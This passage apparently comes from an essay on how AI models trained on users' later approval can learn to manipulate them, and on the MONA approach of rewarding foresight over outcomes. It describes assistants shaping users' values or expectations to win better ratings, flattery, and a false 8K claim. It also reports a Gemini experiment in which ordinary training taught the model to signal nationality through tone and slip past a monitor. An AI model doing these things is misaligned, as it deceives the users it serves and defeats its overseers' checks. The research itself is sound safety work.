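| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

If Bob's values at each moment count, the system has to show him the theories at least three times before doing so produces a net gain, whereas one showing is enough if only his final values count. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe the hindsight standard as giving carte blanche for influence.

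We can't tell from the numbers alone that the influence is bad. Suppose the system instead coaxes Bob through physiotherapy, which he hates at first and later values. The totals could be identical, yet most people would trust his final judgement. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can change whether the influence seems desirable, even when the mathematics stays the same.

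Trusting the earlier self is also risky. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find fault with all of them. The most cautious allows the system to influence someone only if, in every state of mind they could reach, they would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. An assistant that followed it might have to refuse to advise the woman about her job.

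Training on longer-term outcomes can also discourage manipulation. Clickbait raises engagement today but makes users distrust the recommendations later, so a system trained only on today's clicks will favour it, while one trained on a longer period may not. Hindsight ratings would similarly penalise an assistant whose flattery users soon tire of, but they would reward one whose influence lasts.

These are constructed examples, and Carroll and colleagues did not train an assistant on people's later approval. The examples show that the incentive exists but not how strong it would be. It is probably weak if the woman asks one question and comes back two years later, because the assistant has only one answer to influence her with. If she talks to it every week, it could keep drawing her attention to what is good about the new city. That might be kind and might help her settle in, but it would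 also raise her rating of the original advice, whether or not the advice was good.

The assistant could also influence the rating before she moves. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong point out that when people misattribute disappointment, others have a reason to manage their expectations. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings might learn to tell every user that the first year will be dreadful, so that an ordinary year comes as a relief. This exaggeration could put her off a good move, though a realistic warning would help her prepare.

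Sharma and colleagues suggest asking instead whether someone's judgements and actions fit her own values, meaning the deeper principles that guide her across many situations. Alice could be content without meeting this standard. They also warn that small distortions can compound, as when people lose themselves over decades in a relationship, possibly without realising it. But a rating can't easily measure whether someone is living by her own values, because if the assistant has changed what a user thinks she values, she will consult the changed values when she answers.

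### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Another approach is to keep outcomes out of the reward altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for this, and the title stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's early actions earn credit for rewards that arrive later, so it can learn to take a step whose only purpose is to set up a later reward. In MONA, training credits each action only with

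$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. The overseer looks ahead, but the training does not. Applied to the job offer, someone would judge whether "go" was likely to work out, and the assistant would gain nothing by spending the next two years persuading the woman that it had.

In one of their experiments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve each loan. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

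With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA and the same feedback, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's estimate with the outcome of a loan decision, which a fixed version of the model made after each rewritten application. This outcome became the approval score. The hinting came back, because the rewriting model could now gain by steering the model making the decision. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. They cite this result as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback and mention Liang and colleagues' work on hindsight simulation.

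The experiment had two steps and no human users, so it is only indirect evidence about an assistant shaping a person's feelings. A model trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose plans people may not understand, and do not recommend it for current ones.

MONA also doesn't solve the original problem with immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer can earn its reward in a single step. The model still gains by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, as when the chatbot told shoppers that a television had 8K resolution.

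Liang and colleagues can reply that nothing the assistant says can bias their simulation. This is a good answer when the assistant might misrepresent facts. A simulation also takes minutes, so the assistant doesn't have two years to influence the user.

But the person who rates the simulated outcome has also read the conversation. Suppose the assistant has told the woman that a hard year abroad is how people find out who they are. She may then approve of a simulated lonely winter. Liang and colleagues' theory does not account for this because it treats the user's preferences as fixed, while in Carroll and colleagues' model they can change. A developer could show the outcome to a rater who had not read the conversation, but that rater would know less about what the woman cares about.

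The overseer in MONA has the opposite weakness. Estimating how the move will feel is affective forecasting, with its usual errors, and the forecast is usually about a stranger. Farquhar and colleagues do allow overseers to put a lot of work into their estimates, even whole research projects, so an overseer could draw on reports from people who have already moved or stayed. Those reports would still reflect how well people coped, but the assistant would not have influenced how they coped.
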